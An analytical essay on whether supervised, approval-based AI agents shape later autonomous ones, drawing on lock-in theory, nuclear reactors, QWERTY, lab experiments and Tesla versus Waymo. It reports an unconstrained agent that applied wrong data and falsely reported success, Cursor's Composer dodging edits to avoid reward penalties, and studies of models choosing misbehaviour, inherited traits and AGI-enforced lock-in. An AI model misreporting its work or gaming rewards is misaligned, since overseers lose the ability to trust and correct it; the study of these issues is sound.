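Seven of the unconstrained version's eight failures involved ambiguous names or jobs with several steps. When a user asked to change John's phone number and there were three Johns, the unconstrained version picked one, applied the wrong data and reported success. The bounded version listed all three and prompted the user to choose. The controls also gave the model better information. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and a phone number, the bounded version named the missing fields and fixed the problem in one round. The unconstrained version received a generic error, guessed, and took three rounds.

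This was a small test of the researchers' own system in a single application, without live data. They ran each task once per version and chose many of the tasks to provoke failures. A stronger model might have asked about the three Johns even without special controls. The timings are also little help in judging how much approval slows an agent, because they come from routine requests that the bounded version could normally run without approval. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that removing controls always makes an agent more productive. If buyers care about finished and correct work, they may prefer a slightly slower agent.

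The bounded version also handled 17 of the 25 tasks without human intervention, so it was already an autonomous agent for much of its work. A firm under pressure to drop per-action approval could keep the permission limits and the automatic checks. Two agents might both work all night without approvals, but one might have access to a single database and keep a log that an auditor can read, while the other has access to the company's whole network. Competition could push firms to adopt agents without determining which kind they adopt, especially if the two cost about the same to run. Earlier decisions about permissions and records might then determine the choice.

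## The view that the supervised stage shapes what follows

The entrenchment view holds that competition may well push companies toward agents that work alone, but that the people who build and regulate those agents start from what the supervised stage left behind. Jedlička applies path dependence to AI in this way, using the term "foundational imprints" for early choices about designs, data, interfaces and rules that have lasting effects on later models and how people deploy them. His examples include the choice between releasing a model for anyone to download and keeping it behind a company's own interface, and China's content rules, which seem to explain why some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. Developers may pass such behaviour on to successor models.

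Jedlička mainly argues against scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI with hardly any strikes, political movements or backlash. He thinks so little resistance is unlikely. His paper gives reasons to look for imprints of the supervised stage but contains no measurements, so it doesn't estimate how long they last.

### Why organisations keep old arrangements

David's essay on institutions describes a general mechanism, in response to economists who assumed that people reshape an institution whenever they would benefit. He points out that the American central bank still consists of 12 regional banks because of who influenced the 1913 legislation.

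Besides the shared expectations described earlier, David gives two reasons for this persistence. One is that an organisation must compress information before using it, and its members must learn a code for doing so. The economist Kenneth Arrow called learning such a code an irreversible investment. The car insurer's yes-or-no records are one such code, and its managers and auditors have learned to read it. If an agent spends an hour negotiating with a garage, its work must be reduced to the same format, or everybody has to learn a new one. People also get better at noticing whatever fits the code and worse at noticing anything else.

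The other reason is that rules have to fit together. Recruitment, training, pay and monitoring are designed around one another, so changing one disrupts the rest. When an organisation takes on a new function, it adapts the function to its existing rules, and fewer changes are easy to make as the structure grows.

### Technical designs

An assistant may borrow the access rights of the one person it helps, as the bounded system in Sohail and Haider's test did. This makes sense while that person is watching. If the assistant later works overnight for a whole department, somebody has to decide whose rights it should have, and its connectors to other programs may require an employee's login. The easiest solution is to keep using one employee's account, but then the log will record the agent's actions as that employee's.

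Giving each user a separate assistant also postpones deciding how agents should deal with each other. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that the capabilities and alignment of a group of agents depend on the institutions that govern their interactions as well as on the individual models. A company that has only run separate assistants may have no such institutions when its agents start passing work to one another.

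*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how switching costs build up around an agent platform. Companies fit their tests, knowledge bases, workflows and staff skills to one supplier's models. They then depend on that supplier for the ability to produce software, a deeper dependence than relying on a finished program. Schieferdecker argues by analogy with cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces are known to cause lock-in.

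Schieferdecker also expects agents to make software much cheaper to write, which should make a connector or a permission system easier to replace. But she thinks verification could become the bottleneck, so checking that the replacement is correct and secure may remain expensive. If so, technical lock-in would depend less on the code itself than on how much a company has invested in establishing that it can trust the code.

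### Training data

Developers can turn users' approvals into training data. The software company Cursor trained an autocomplete model on which of its suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor then used a similar method on Composer, its coding agent. The company converts users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the model, and can release a new version every five hours.

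Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This habit works only when a person is there to answer. Composer's editing rate was falling steeply when Cursor noticed the problem. Supervised use had shaped the agent's behavior, but Cursor was able to correct it by rewriting part of the reward function. Jackson and colleagues also expect that as tasks get longer, users will check in only every few hours and judge the finished result. Reactions to single edits would then matter less in training.

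Since April 24, 2026, GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, has trained its models on individual users' data unless they opt out. The data include which suggestions users accept or modify. GitHub excludes business and enterprise plans, so this training can shape later models around the habits of individual subscribers, but mostly not around those of companies with formal code review.

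Users learn from models too, and the two kinds of learning can reinforce each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and *N* − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. The false confidence comes from double counting, because users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their opinions. The same could happen with approvals if programmers learn from an assistant what good code looks like and then reward the assistant for producing it. Software tests would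 work against this because they provide evidence from outside the loop. In real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sustained drops in the diversity of users' messages after some new versions came out, but also some increases.

Researchers can more easily test how long a trait lasts in a model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only what the models read about AI. They then asked each model to choose between behaving well and misbehaving in thousands of scenarios.

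| Texts about AI in the training data | Misbehaving choices before further training |
|---|---|
| The ordinary amount | 45% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% |
| Extra texts about misbehaving AI | 51% |

All the models then went through the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When the prompt also asked for good behaviour, the ordinary model still misbehaved in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples, so the effect of those examples had lasted. The model trained on the bad examples now behaved better than the ordinary one, which means their harmful effect had not persisted. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training produced most of the benefit, so a developer can make up for a poor start fairly late.

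These results could matter for agents because people have written a lot about the assistants of the supervised stage, and later models will be trained on it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, stories about assistants that ask before acting might make later agents more inclined to ask. Tice and colleagues did not test for that habit.

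A trait can also pass from model to model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a small model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone, and repeated the process ten times. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The share fell to 56% after one round and 21% after ten. Measures of the preference in the models' internal activity declined more slowly, and a trace remained even when a changed prompt stopped all mention of owls.

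Vo and colleagues ran three such chains, two of which they chose because the first model's output suited the experiment. They cannot tell whether the preference would eventually vanish or settle at some low level. In Page's terms, the experiment shows outcome dependence but leaves equilibrium dependence open. Such a trait might disappear sooner if a company started each model afresh and trained it on many sources, though nobody in this experiment was trying to remove it.

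### Incentives

The insurer's supplier can lose a lot of revenue from a better agent if it charges for each clerk's licence. Suppose it charges $40 a month for each of 1,000 clerks, or $480,000 a year. If the agent lets 300 clerks do the work, revenue falls to $144,000. To make up the loss, the supplier would have to raise its price to about $133 a month per clerk or charge in some other way. A supplier that charges for computation earns more when agents run for longer.

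Customers also make investments. Schieferdecker notes that a technology like AI pays off only after companies have reorganised their processes and trained their staff. Supervised tools can already bring in enough to justify this spending. She cites field experiments with 4,867 software developers in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, although the results varied considerably. A firm that has reorganised around assisted workers has less to gain from reorganising again.

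Staffing plans can make a later change harder to undo. If the insurer cuts 700 clerks and lowers its prices, it will struggle to pay for new reviewers when errors rise. By then the remaining clerks may also have lost skill, as in the model that Huang and Vishnoi (2026) analyse in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Jedlička expects something similar in politics, where people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc that defends its growth, while those who have lost work or autonomy could organise against it.

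The insurer's figures are invented. A new supplier with no licence revenue to protect could undercut the old one, so incentives left over from the supervised stage are likely to last only where competition is weak or where a law or contract preserves the old way of charging.

### Institutions

David observes that institutions sort people into roles, such as doctor and patient or judge and advocate, and recruit replacements to fit those roles. People refine a role as they use it, and it doesn't wear out as a machine does. "Approver" could become one of these roles, with a job description, a training course and a salary grade. A company might keep hiring approvers long after they stopped catching errors.

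Liability rules set during the supervised stage could also persist. Suppose a clerk approves a wrong payment that an AI drafted, and a court holds the insurer responsible rather than the software supplier. When an agent later makes the same mistake alone, another court may look for the nearest equivalent of the clerk, perhaps the manager who switched the agent on. David notes that where courts follow precedent, anyone who expects many similar lawsuits has a reason to spend heavily on the first ones. An AI supplier would therefore want to win its early cases while there is still a human approver to blame. This is an inference from how the common law works, not from any ruling about AI.

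Legislators can establish a rule more firmly than courts or companies. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a long dispute between railways with different gauges. A law requiring a human approver for certain decisions could similarly settle the rule for AI, at least in one country. He considers full global standardisation unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. The supervised stage may therefore have different lasting effects in different places.

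According to David, institutions adapt less easily than technology, and this also makes them liable to collapse suddenly or fall to a competitor. An approval department might look permanent for fifteen years and then disappear within months of a takeover. So a long period without change is weak evidence that an arrangement could survive strong pressure.

### From product lock-in to the long run

Some philosophers and AI researchers make the far larger claim that arrangements from this century could last about as long as civilisation does. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

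Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. A standard identity divides it into two parts:

variance now = average variance left in 2100 + variance that this century's events explain.

If MacAskill is right, this century's events explain about a third of the difference between good and bad futures, and later events explain the rest. The figure is his personal judgment and doesn't come from a calculation.

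Of the mechanisms MacAskill describes, the closest to AI deployment is an institution run by AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A government could give such a system a constitution to enforce, store copies of the system in many places, and restart the original whenever the government suspected that the working version's goals had drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. His other mechanisms include people who live indefinitely, the power to design the values of new beings, and settlers who can defend whole star systems against any attacker.

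Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. This definition covers more than situations that are hard to leave, because it includes rulers who could change course but predictably won't. They argue that an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and protect it. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are least sure whether people could align the AI such an institution would rely on and keep its goals from drifting.

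Ordinary product lock-in is much weaker because the forces that normally bring change still operate. The first two columns below are based on Finnveden and colleagues' account of why past regimes fell. The third shows how the same pressures would affect an insurer's rule that a clerk must approve each payment.

| What ended past regimes | How an AGI-based institution might resist it | How the insurer's rule might end |
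|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | It faces no serious outside rival | A competitor without the rule takes the customers |
| Ageing and death | AI systems don't age, and copies replace lost ones | The managers who wanted the rule retire |
| New technology that favours new values | Major inventions eventually run out | A better model makes the clerk look unnecessary |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems outnumber everyone else | Clerks stop reading what they approve |

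MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" could connect the two. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. To last indefinitely, it would also need its risk of failure per term to fall quickly enough. With a constant 5% risk, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten terms and would almost certainly fall eventually. It would have about a 90% chance of never falling if the risk started at 5% and halved with each term.

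A rule about approvals would last in this way only if it survived until somebody could build an AGI-based institution and the builders wrote it in. MacAskill suggests that the US Constitution could follow such a route if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds institutions on liberal ideas. The wait might be short, since in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, begins within ten years. Even a habit that would fade in thirty years could matter if people made lasting decisions before it faded.

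One reader of that summary objected that several long-lived institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting, so natural selection would continue to change the outcome. MacAskill's argument holds only if one power dominates or defence becomes so much easier than attack that rivals can't displace each other. Jedlička would add that people may revolt well before either happens. Most product habits will probably never reach this point, and the long-run argument applies mainly to rules about who controls powerful AI and how those in control can be overruled.

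### Good habits and careless ones

Some lasting arrangements would be worth having. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights, and they see a case for institutions that people can change only in a few ways they endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. The nearest equivalent in AI deployment is the habit of logging what agents do, interrupting them and correcting them. If this habit lasts, people can still change almost everything else.

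A bounded start doesn't guarantee this habit. If clerks approve everything unread, their employer may come to treat a signature as enough, and the model may learn that nobody checks its work. A company that begins with autonomous agents but keeps full logs and rehearses shutting them down could leave its successors better prepared. The entrenchment view by itself therefore favours neither order. It makes the quality of the first deployments more important, whether or not a person approves each step.

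Good habits can also disappear. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines what developers disclose about training data from one release to the next. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share from each, while later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions. David's point about interlocking rules suggests why logging might last longer if other organisations come to rely on it. The car insurer could not quietly drop a log that its auditors need to sign the accounts, as it could one that only its managers read.

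## Do early technology choices last?

Economists have long disagreed about how often an early lead lets a worse technology keep its market. Arthur gave the theory of this lock-in its standard form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a model he first described in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model shows when early adopters can decide what everyone after them uses, so it is useful for checking the claim that supervised tools will shape autonomous agents.

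### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, so nobody can wait to see which technology does better. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each person takes whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it for good.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
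|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*ᵣ + *r* × *n*ᴀ | *b*ᵣ + *r* × *n*ʙ |
| Type S | *a*ₛ + *s* × *n*ᴀ | *b*ₛ + *s* × *n*ʙ |

The *a* and *b* terms represent adopters' tastes, while *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ count the earlier adopters of each technology. Each earlier adopter changes a technology's value by *r* for one type of adopter and *s* for the other. Returns are increasing if *r* and *s* are positive, as they might be for an aircraft that gets more reliable as airlines gain experience with it. They are diminishing if *r* and *s* are negative, as with hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first.

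A type S adopter will give up B once A's lead outweighs the difference in taste, which happens when

*n*ᴀ − *n*ʙ > (*b*ₛ − *a*ₛ)/*s*.

Suppose both types value their favourite at 1.95 more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. The threshold is then 1.95/0.1 = 19.5. Once A leads by 20, even people who prefer B choose A. Each of them adds to A's lead, so nobody ever chooses B again. The same happens to A if B leads by 20.

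Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, depending on who happens to arrive next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an explanatory appendix, identifies this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one has nothing left. If A starts with a lead of *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 20)/40, and the market locks after an average of (20 − *x*)(20 + *x*) further adoptions. From an even start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and locking takes an average of 400 adoptions. A head start of 10 raises A's chance to 75% and reduces the average to 300 adoptions.

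The market can still be almost evenly split when it locks in. If it locks in at the 400th adoption, the winner has 210 users and the loser 190, so the winner's share is only 52.5%. The order of arrival alone can also change the outcome, which makes the process path dependent in Page's strict sense. If 20 type R adopters come first and 20 type S adopters follow, all 40 choose A. If the same 40 people arrive in the opposite order, they all choose B. If the types alternate, the market splits evenly and neither technology locks in.

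So far neither technology is better than the other, but a worse one can also win. Suppose everybody has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and improves by 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 9 but would improve by 0.3. The first person sensibly takes A, and so does everybody after, because B can't improve without users. The 101st adopter gets 20 from A, but would have got 39 from B if the first hundred had chosen it.

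A small subsidy can prevent this only if it comes early. In the first example, when A's lead has just reached 20, a type S adopter is better off with A by only 0.05, so a slightly larger subsidy for B would change that person's choice. When the lead is 100, the subsidy would have to be more than 8.05.

### When the users change

Arthur thought the most common case in practice was a different one, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and the conditions then change. He suggested modelling this as a limited run of type R adopters followed only by type S adopters. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system.

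The move from supervised tools to autonomous agents could have the same structure. Suppose early buyers want a design built around approvals (A) and later buyers want one built for unattended work (B). With the numbers above, 20 early buyers are enough to make every later buyer choose A. With 19, A's advantage is 1.9, which is less than 1.95, so the first later buyer chooses B, as do all the others, and the supervised stage has no lasting effect on which design people choose.

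Real buyers vary, so the boundary would be less sharp. Still, the example shows that knowing increasing returns exist isn't enough to predict the result, which also depends on how large the returns are, how long the first stage lasts, and whether the returns keep growing. If additional users stop improving A once it is 1.5 better, no lead can overcome a taste difference of 1.95, and both technologies survive. Arthur mentions this possibility for technologies that eventually leave users with nothing more to learn.

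The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Adopters in it can't switch technologies later, and no one owns a technology and cuts its price to attract users. Arthur also assumes that people ignore what later adopters will do, although he thought expectations would usually strengthen lock-in.

### A reactor for submarines

Nuclear power may be the closest historical example of a technology's first use shaping a later, quite different one. Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator, a material that slows neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Rival designs included reactors that used graphite and gas, and others that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

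Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily for submarines. Submarines need an engine that works without air, which has nothing to do with the price of electricity on land. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

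Light-water reactors got their head start without a clear cost advantage. Estimates from 1954 put two light-water designs at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, with a fast breeder reactor between them at 6.5. The engineer who compared the figures thought even the most expensive design, at 10.3 mills, might be within the margin of uncertainty. By the end of 1960, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more. By then, Westinghouse and General Electric, the two main companies in the naval programme, had finished or begun eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

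Learning was one source of increasing returns. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing the second cut it by another 4%. In Arthur's model, rivals can survive when gains shrink this quickly, so learning alone probably doesn't explain the outcome. Cowan also describes fixed-price contracts in which the manufacturers bore any unforeseen costs, and American subsidies that covered only reactor types tested in the United States.

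Utilities also committed to light-water reactors before they had much evidence. In 1968, the largest one that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. American utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants came online, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on their fixed-price plants, but by then their designs led the industry.

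It is less clear that light water was a mistake. Cowan cites records in which heavy-water reactors ran more reliably. Gillespie and colleagues report that light water was the most economical and reliable type in the government's experimental and demonstration reactors, and that the alternatives failed there. Both findings can be true, because a demonstration measures how good a design has become so far, and the Navy had paid for much of light water's progress. Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the largest net benefits had it been the one to survive, and no test of an undeveloped rival can establish that.

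The case also differs from Arthur's model because a government agency narrowed the field before commercial competition began. This makes it more relevant to AI in one respect, since a large early customer or a regulator could also choose a design for everyone else. But a reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, while a company can test a new agent on last month's cases within days. The company therefore has much less justification for making a large commitment before seeing any results than the buyers who ordered 70 gigawatts of reactors.

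### The dispute over the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, but it is a weaker one than the reactors. In the usual account, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned the layout, schools taught it, and other manufacturers had to follow. In his 1983 paper, Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing and cited a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster.

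Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the record of early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. The claim that QWERTY is inferior had spread widely all the same. Reason's *Typing Errors* mentions a 1996 *Harvard Law Review* article that used the keyboard to support the idea that pure luck picks winners. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the layout was designed deliberately, not by accident, and had a role in its makers' intellectual-property strategy.

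The critics question how good the keyboard is, but not that it has lasted. People still use a layout from the 1870s on phones, which have no type bars to jam. If the critics are right, the keyboard shows first-degree path dependence, in which an early choice lasts but leaves nobody worse off.

### Laboratory markets

Economists can study whether early choices last by creating small markets in which they know which option is better, something historians of the 1870s can't do. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this with 80 people in groups of four, according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the worse one, existed for the first five rounds, and then a competitor appeared.

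In sixty runs of an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, players never got stuck on the inferior platform, according to their account quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*. A better platform that charged a higher fee gained users more slowly but still had 90% of the market after four rounds. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

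Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the original experiment as part of a study with 108 students in Norway and got nearly the same result. The players are in effect two buyers and two sellers choosing between two marketplaces. In one version of the game, everybody earns 9 points a round after fees if all four meet at the better marketplace, and 7 if all four meet at the worse one. A seller who has both buyers to herself at the worse marketplace earns 8. Heggedal and Helland then raised that 8 to 19 and left the other payoffs unchanged.

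This is a large increase, but it applies to a situation that shouldn't last. The other seller, alone at the better marketplace, earns 1 point and would earn 7 by following the buyers. The change therefore doesn't change anyone's best response to what the others do, so standard theory predicts no effect. But coordination collapsed. The better marketplace's share stayed below 30% in the last ten rounds, while with the original payoffs it had stayed above 80% once the players had some practice. Heggedal and Helland explain this by a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat choices that earned them a lot of points before.

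The players didn't settle on the worse marketplace either, so the collapse wasn't lock-in. In the final set of rounds, 27% of them changed their choice from one round to the next with the changed payoffs, compared with 4% with the original ones. But starting with the worse marketplace lowered the chance that a player would later choose the better one, by 11 percentage points with the changed payoffs and 9 points with the original ones, though the evidence for the 9-point figure is weaker.

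These experiments test only one of David's three conditions, the returns to common use. The players had no equipment to replace and nothing to relearn, they could read the value of each platform from a table, and only three other people had to move with them, so it isn't surprising that most groups escaped. The Marginal Revolution post, which otherwise argues against the theory, makes an exception for languages, where switching is hard. Utilities that had ordered reactors were also much worse off than the players, since they had already spent the money and didn't know which design was best.

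Real platforms also have owners who can help users move together. Weyl and White (2015) argue that platforms often delay making money from usage until they have enough users, which makes inefficient lock-in much less likely. They see more danger in fragmentation, where users stay divided among too many platforms. An AI company with a better agent could likewise pay for its customers' first year of migration, whereas no inventor of a better railway gauge could have paid to convert a whole country's railways.

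### Which parts of an AI agent might last

Lock-in is therefore most likely when a technology keeps getting more useful as more people adopt it, when switching means abandoning expensive investments or persuading many others to switch too, and when people commit before they can compare alternatives. These conditions apply to some parts of an AI agent much more than to others.

The model is probably the easiest part to replace. Arthur's adopters keep a machine for good, whereas most companies rent access to a model and can often switch by changing a setting. New models can also make old advantages obsolete, so lock-in depends on how much of a lead survives each release. In Arthur's terms, suppose 8 buyers who prefer A arrive between releases, and each release wipes out half of A's lead. The lead grows from 8 to 12, then 14, then 15, and never gets past 16, so it can't reach the 20 that would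 lock the market. If 90% of the lead survives each release, it passes 20 in the third round.

The way companies arrange their agents doesn't seem to carry over much. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes a common design in which a coordinating program passes work to several subagents, each with its own instructions and tools. Companies often gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, so the software's structure matched the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents inside a single customer-facing agent, which slowed the agent down and made its tone hard to keep consistent.

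Many of these companies have since moved the work back into one main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several customers, a single agent that loads instructions as needed frequently gave better results than the divided design, often at lower cost. In some of the proposed designs Anthropic reviewed, the model could now work without most of the structure. Clear instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would have covered most cases. These examples show that companies can abandon an agent design within a few years of adopting it, whereas railways could not change their track that quickly. They don't show how often such redesigns succeed, because Anthropic chose them and sells the platform on which the agents run.

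Simplifying an agent can also remove useful limits. Anthropic still recommends subagents for checking work, running tasks in parallel and keeping permissions separate. If a company merges a subagent that could only read invoices with one that could pay them, it has to rebuild the separation between reading and paying inside the combined agent. The company might lose its habit of limiting access simply because the limit was built into a structure that nobody needed any more.

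Cheaper code reduces only part of the cost of switching if, as Schieferdecker warns, checking the replacement stays expensive. Suppose the car insurer from the earlier examples would have to spend $200,000 on rewriting its connections to other programs and $300,000 on testing the new system and retraining its staff. A better system would save it $400,000, so it stays with the old one. If AI then cuts the price of rewriting by 90%, the total falls from $500,000 to $320,000, and switching becomes worthwhile. But even if rewriting were free, switching would still cost $300,000, so a system that saved only $250,000 would not be worth the move unless testing and retraining got cheaper too.

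Connection standards are the closest parallel to railway gauge. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, gives AI models a common way to use other programs. With 5 models and 200 programs, separate connections between every pair would require 1,000 pieces of software. With a shared protocol, each model and each program needs only one, or 205 in total. Each new program makes the protocol more useful to the makers of models, and each new model makes it more useful to the makers of programs. This is the kind of increasing return Arthur described, and it doesn't depend on which model is currently best.

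A better protocol would be at a disadvantage because the old one already works with everything. But a translating program can let both protocols operate side by side, an option railways mostly lacked. Translation works well when both protocols can record the same information. If the old protocol has no way to record whether an agent acted on an employee's orders or on its own, a translator can't supply that information, and every program that still uses the old protocol will lack it.

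The protocol also shows how a supervised design can fail to last. Its early specification recommended that a person always be able to refuse an agent's request to use a tool. Because this was only a recommendation, developers could use the protocol for agents that ran without such a person. As the shared format spread, the supervision its designers had in mind didn't have to spread with it. A standard that required proof of approval before each action would probably have been harder to ignore, though it might have attracted fewer users.

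Gaps in stored data create a different difficulty. The insurer can change its record format in an afternoon, but it can't recover the telephone calls that its clerks didn't record in 2024. If it needs three years of complete cases to test an agent properly, a company that kept full records from the start is three years ahead. This lead is temporary, and simulated cases might shorten it, but it could still decide who wins a market if the returns to early adoption are strong.

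Organisational routines may last longest, because a new model does not make a department obsolete in the way it makes code obsolete. For example, the subagents that copied an organisation chart took their structure from the departments that built them. When the company merges those subagents, the departments can keep their separate budgets and their own views on who must approve what, and the next agent will have to work with them too.

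## Two routes to driverless cars

Tesla and Google both set out to build self-driving cars, but they limited their early systems in different ways. Tesla sold driver assistance that a person must supervise and tried to improve it until it needed no supervision. Google tested a similar product, dropped it, and ran cars without drivers in small mapped areas, which it then expanded. Its project became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

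SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and must get itself to safety if something goes wrong. Level 2 is looser supervision than per-action approval, because the car acts without waiting and the driver can only override it.

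### Why Google dropped the supervised car

In the fall of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for the freeway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay full attention, and they knew they were on camera. One of them still turned around at 65 mph to look for his laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone.

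John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that Google had seen highway driving as a quick way to get a product to market. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that test users napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones. Krafcik thought better engineering would make this worse. In a speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he argued that people trust driver assistance too much precisely when it works well.

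Waymo uses the term "Handoff Problem" for the difficulty of returning control to an inattentive person. It cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, enough time for a car at 65 mph to travel about 0.3 miles. Even after responding, the driver may not know what the surrounding traffic is doing.

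Besides the attention problem, Waymo changed course because it wanted to serve people who can't drive, and CleanTechnica (2017) reports that Google also feared too much liability. The story of the trial comes almost entirely from the company, whose anecdotes don't include how many volunteers stopped paying attention or how often. The story is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem was, though it is still good evidence of why Google changed course.

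### What each start led to

The most basic difference is what happens when the car can't work out what to do. Tesla's system could hand control to the driver, but a car with no driver needs another fallback. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares Waymo's solution to the diversion airports along an airliner's route. The car has already identified a safe place to stop, where it can ask remote staff for help, and they advise it without driving it.

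Tesla would find it hard to provide Waymo's kind of remote support to its customers. DSHR's Blog reports about 70 remote operators for roughly 2,000 Waymo cars, and 1.1 million users of Tesla's driver assistance, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). At Waymo's ratio, Tesla would need nearly 40,000 operators. The real number would be lower, since private cars are parked most of the day, but Tesla would still have to pay operators to replace the customers it has relied on as the backup.

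Tesla's early choices have lasted longest in its *sensors and computers*. Google's supervised prototype already had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so its richer set of sensors didn't result from dropping the supervised product. Tesla sold millions of cars with a more limited set. In 2024, according to The Information, one of its executives said, "All our vehicles today are Robotaxis". A year later, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that millions of cars already on the road would become fully self-driving "with a software update", according to CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript* (2025).

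Many of those cars have an older computer, for which Tesla now makes a "lite" version of its software, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, reports that roughly 4 million cars have this computer and that Musk has blamed a hardware bug for the computer's limited memory bandwidth. In October, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about upgrades, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). Assuming a replacement costs $1,000 per car, the total would be $4 billion, about ten times Tesla's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. David thought this kind of investment holds an early choice in place.

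The two companies' data and maps also differ. By October 2025, Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles with supervised FSD on whatever roads they used, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. Waymo's cars have driven far fewer miles, on city roads that the company maps beforehand. But data from Waymo's driverless miles show how the car performs when nobody is there to correct it, whereas a driver may have prevented crashes during Tesla's supervised miles.

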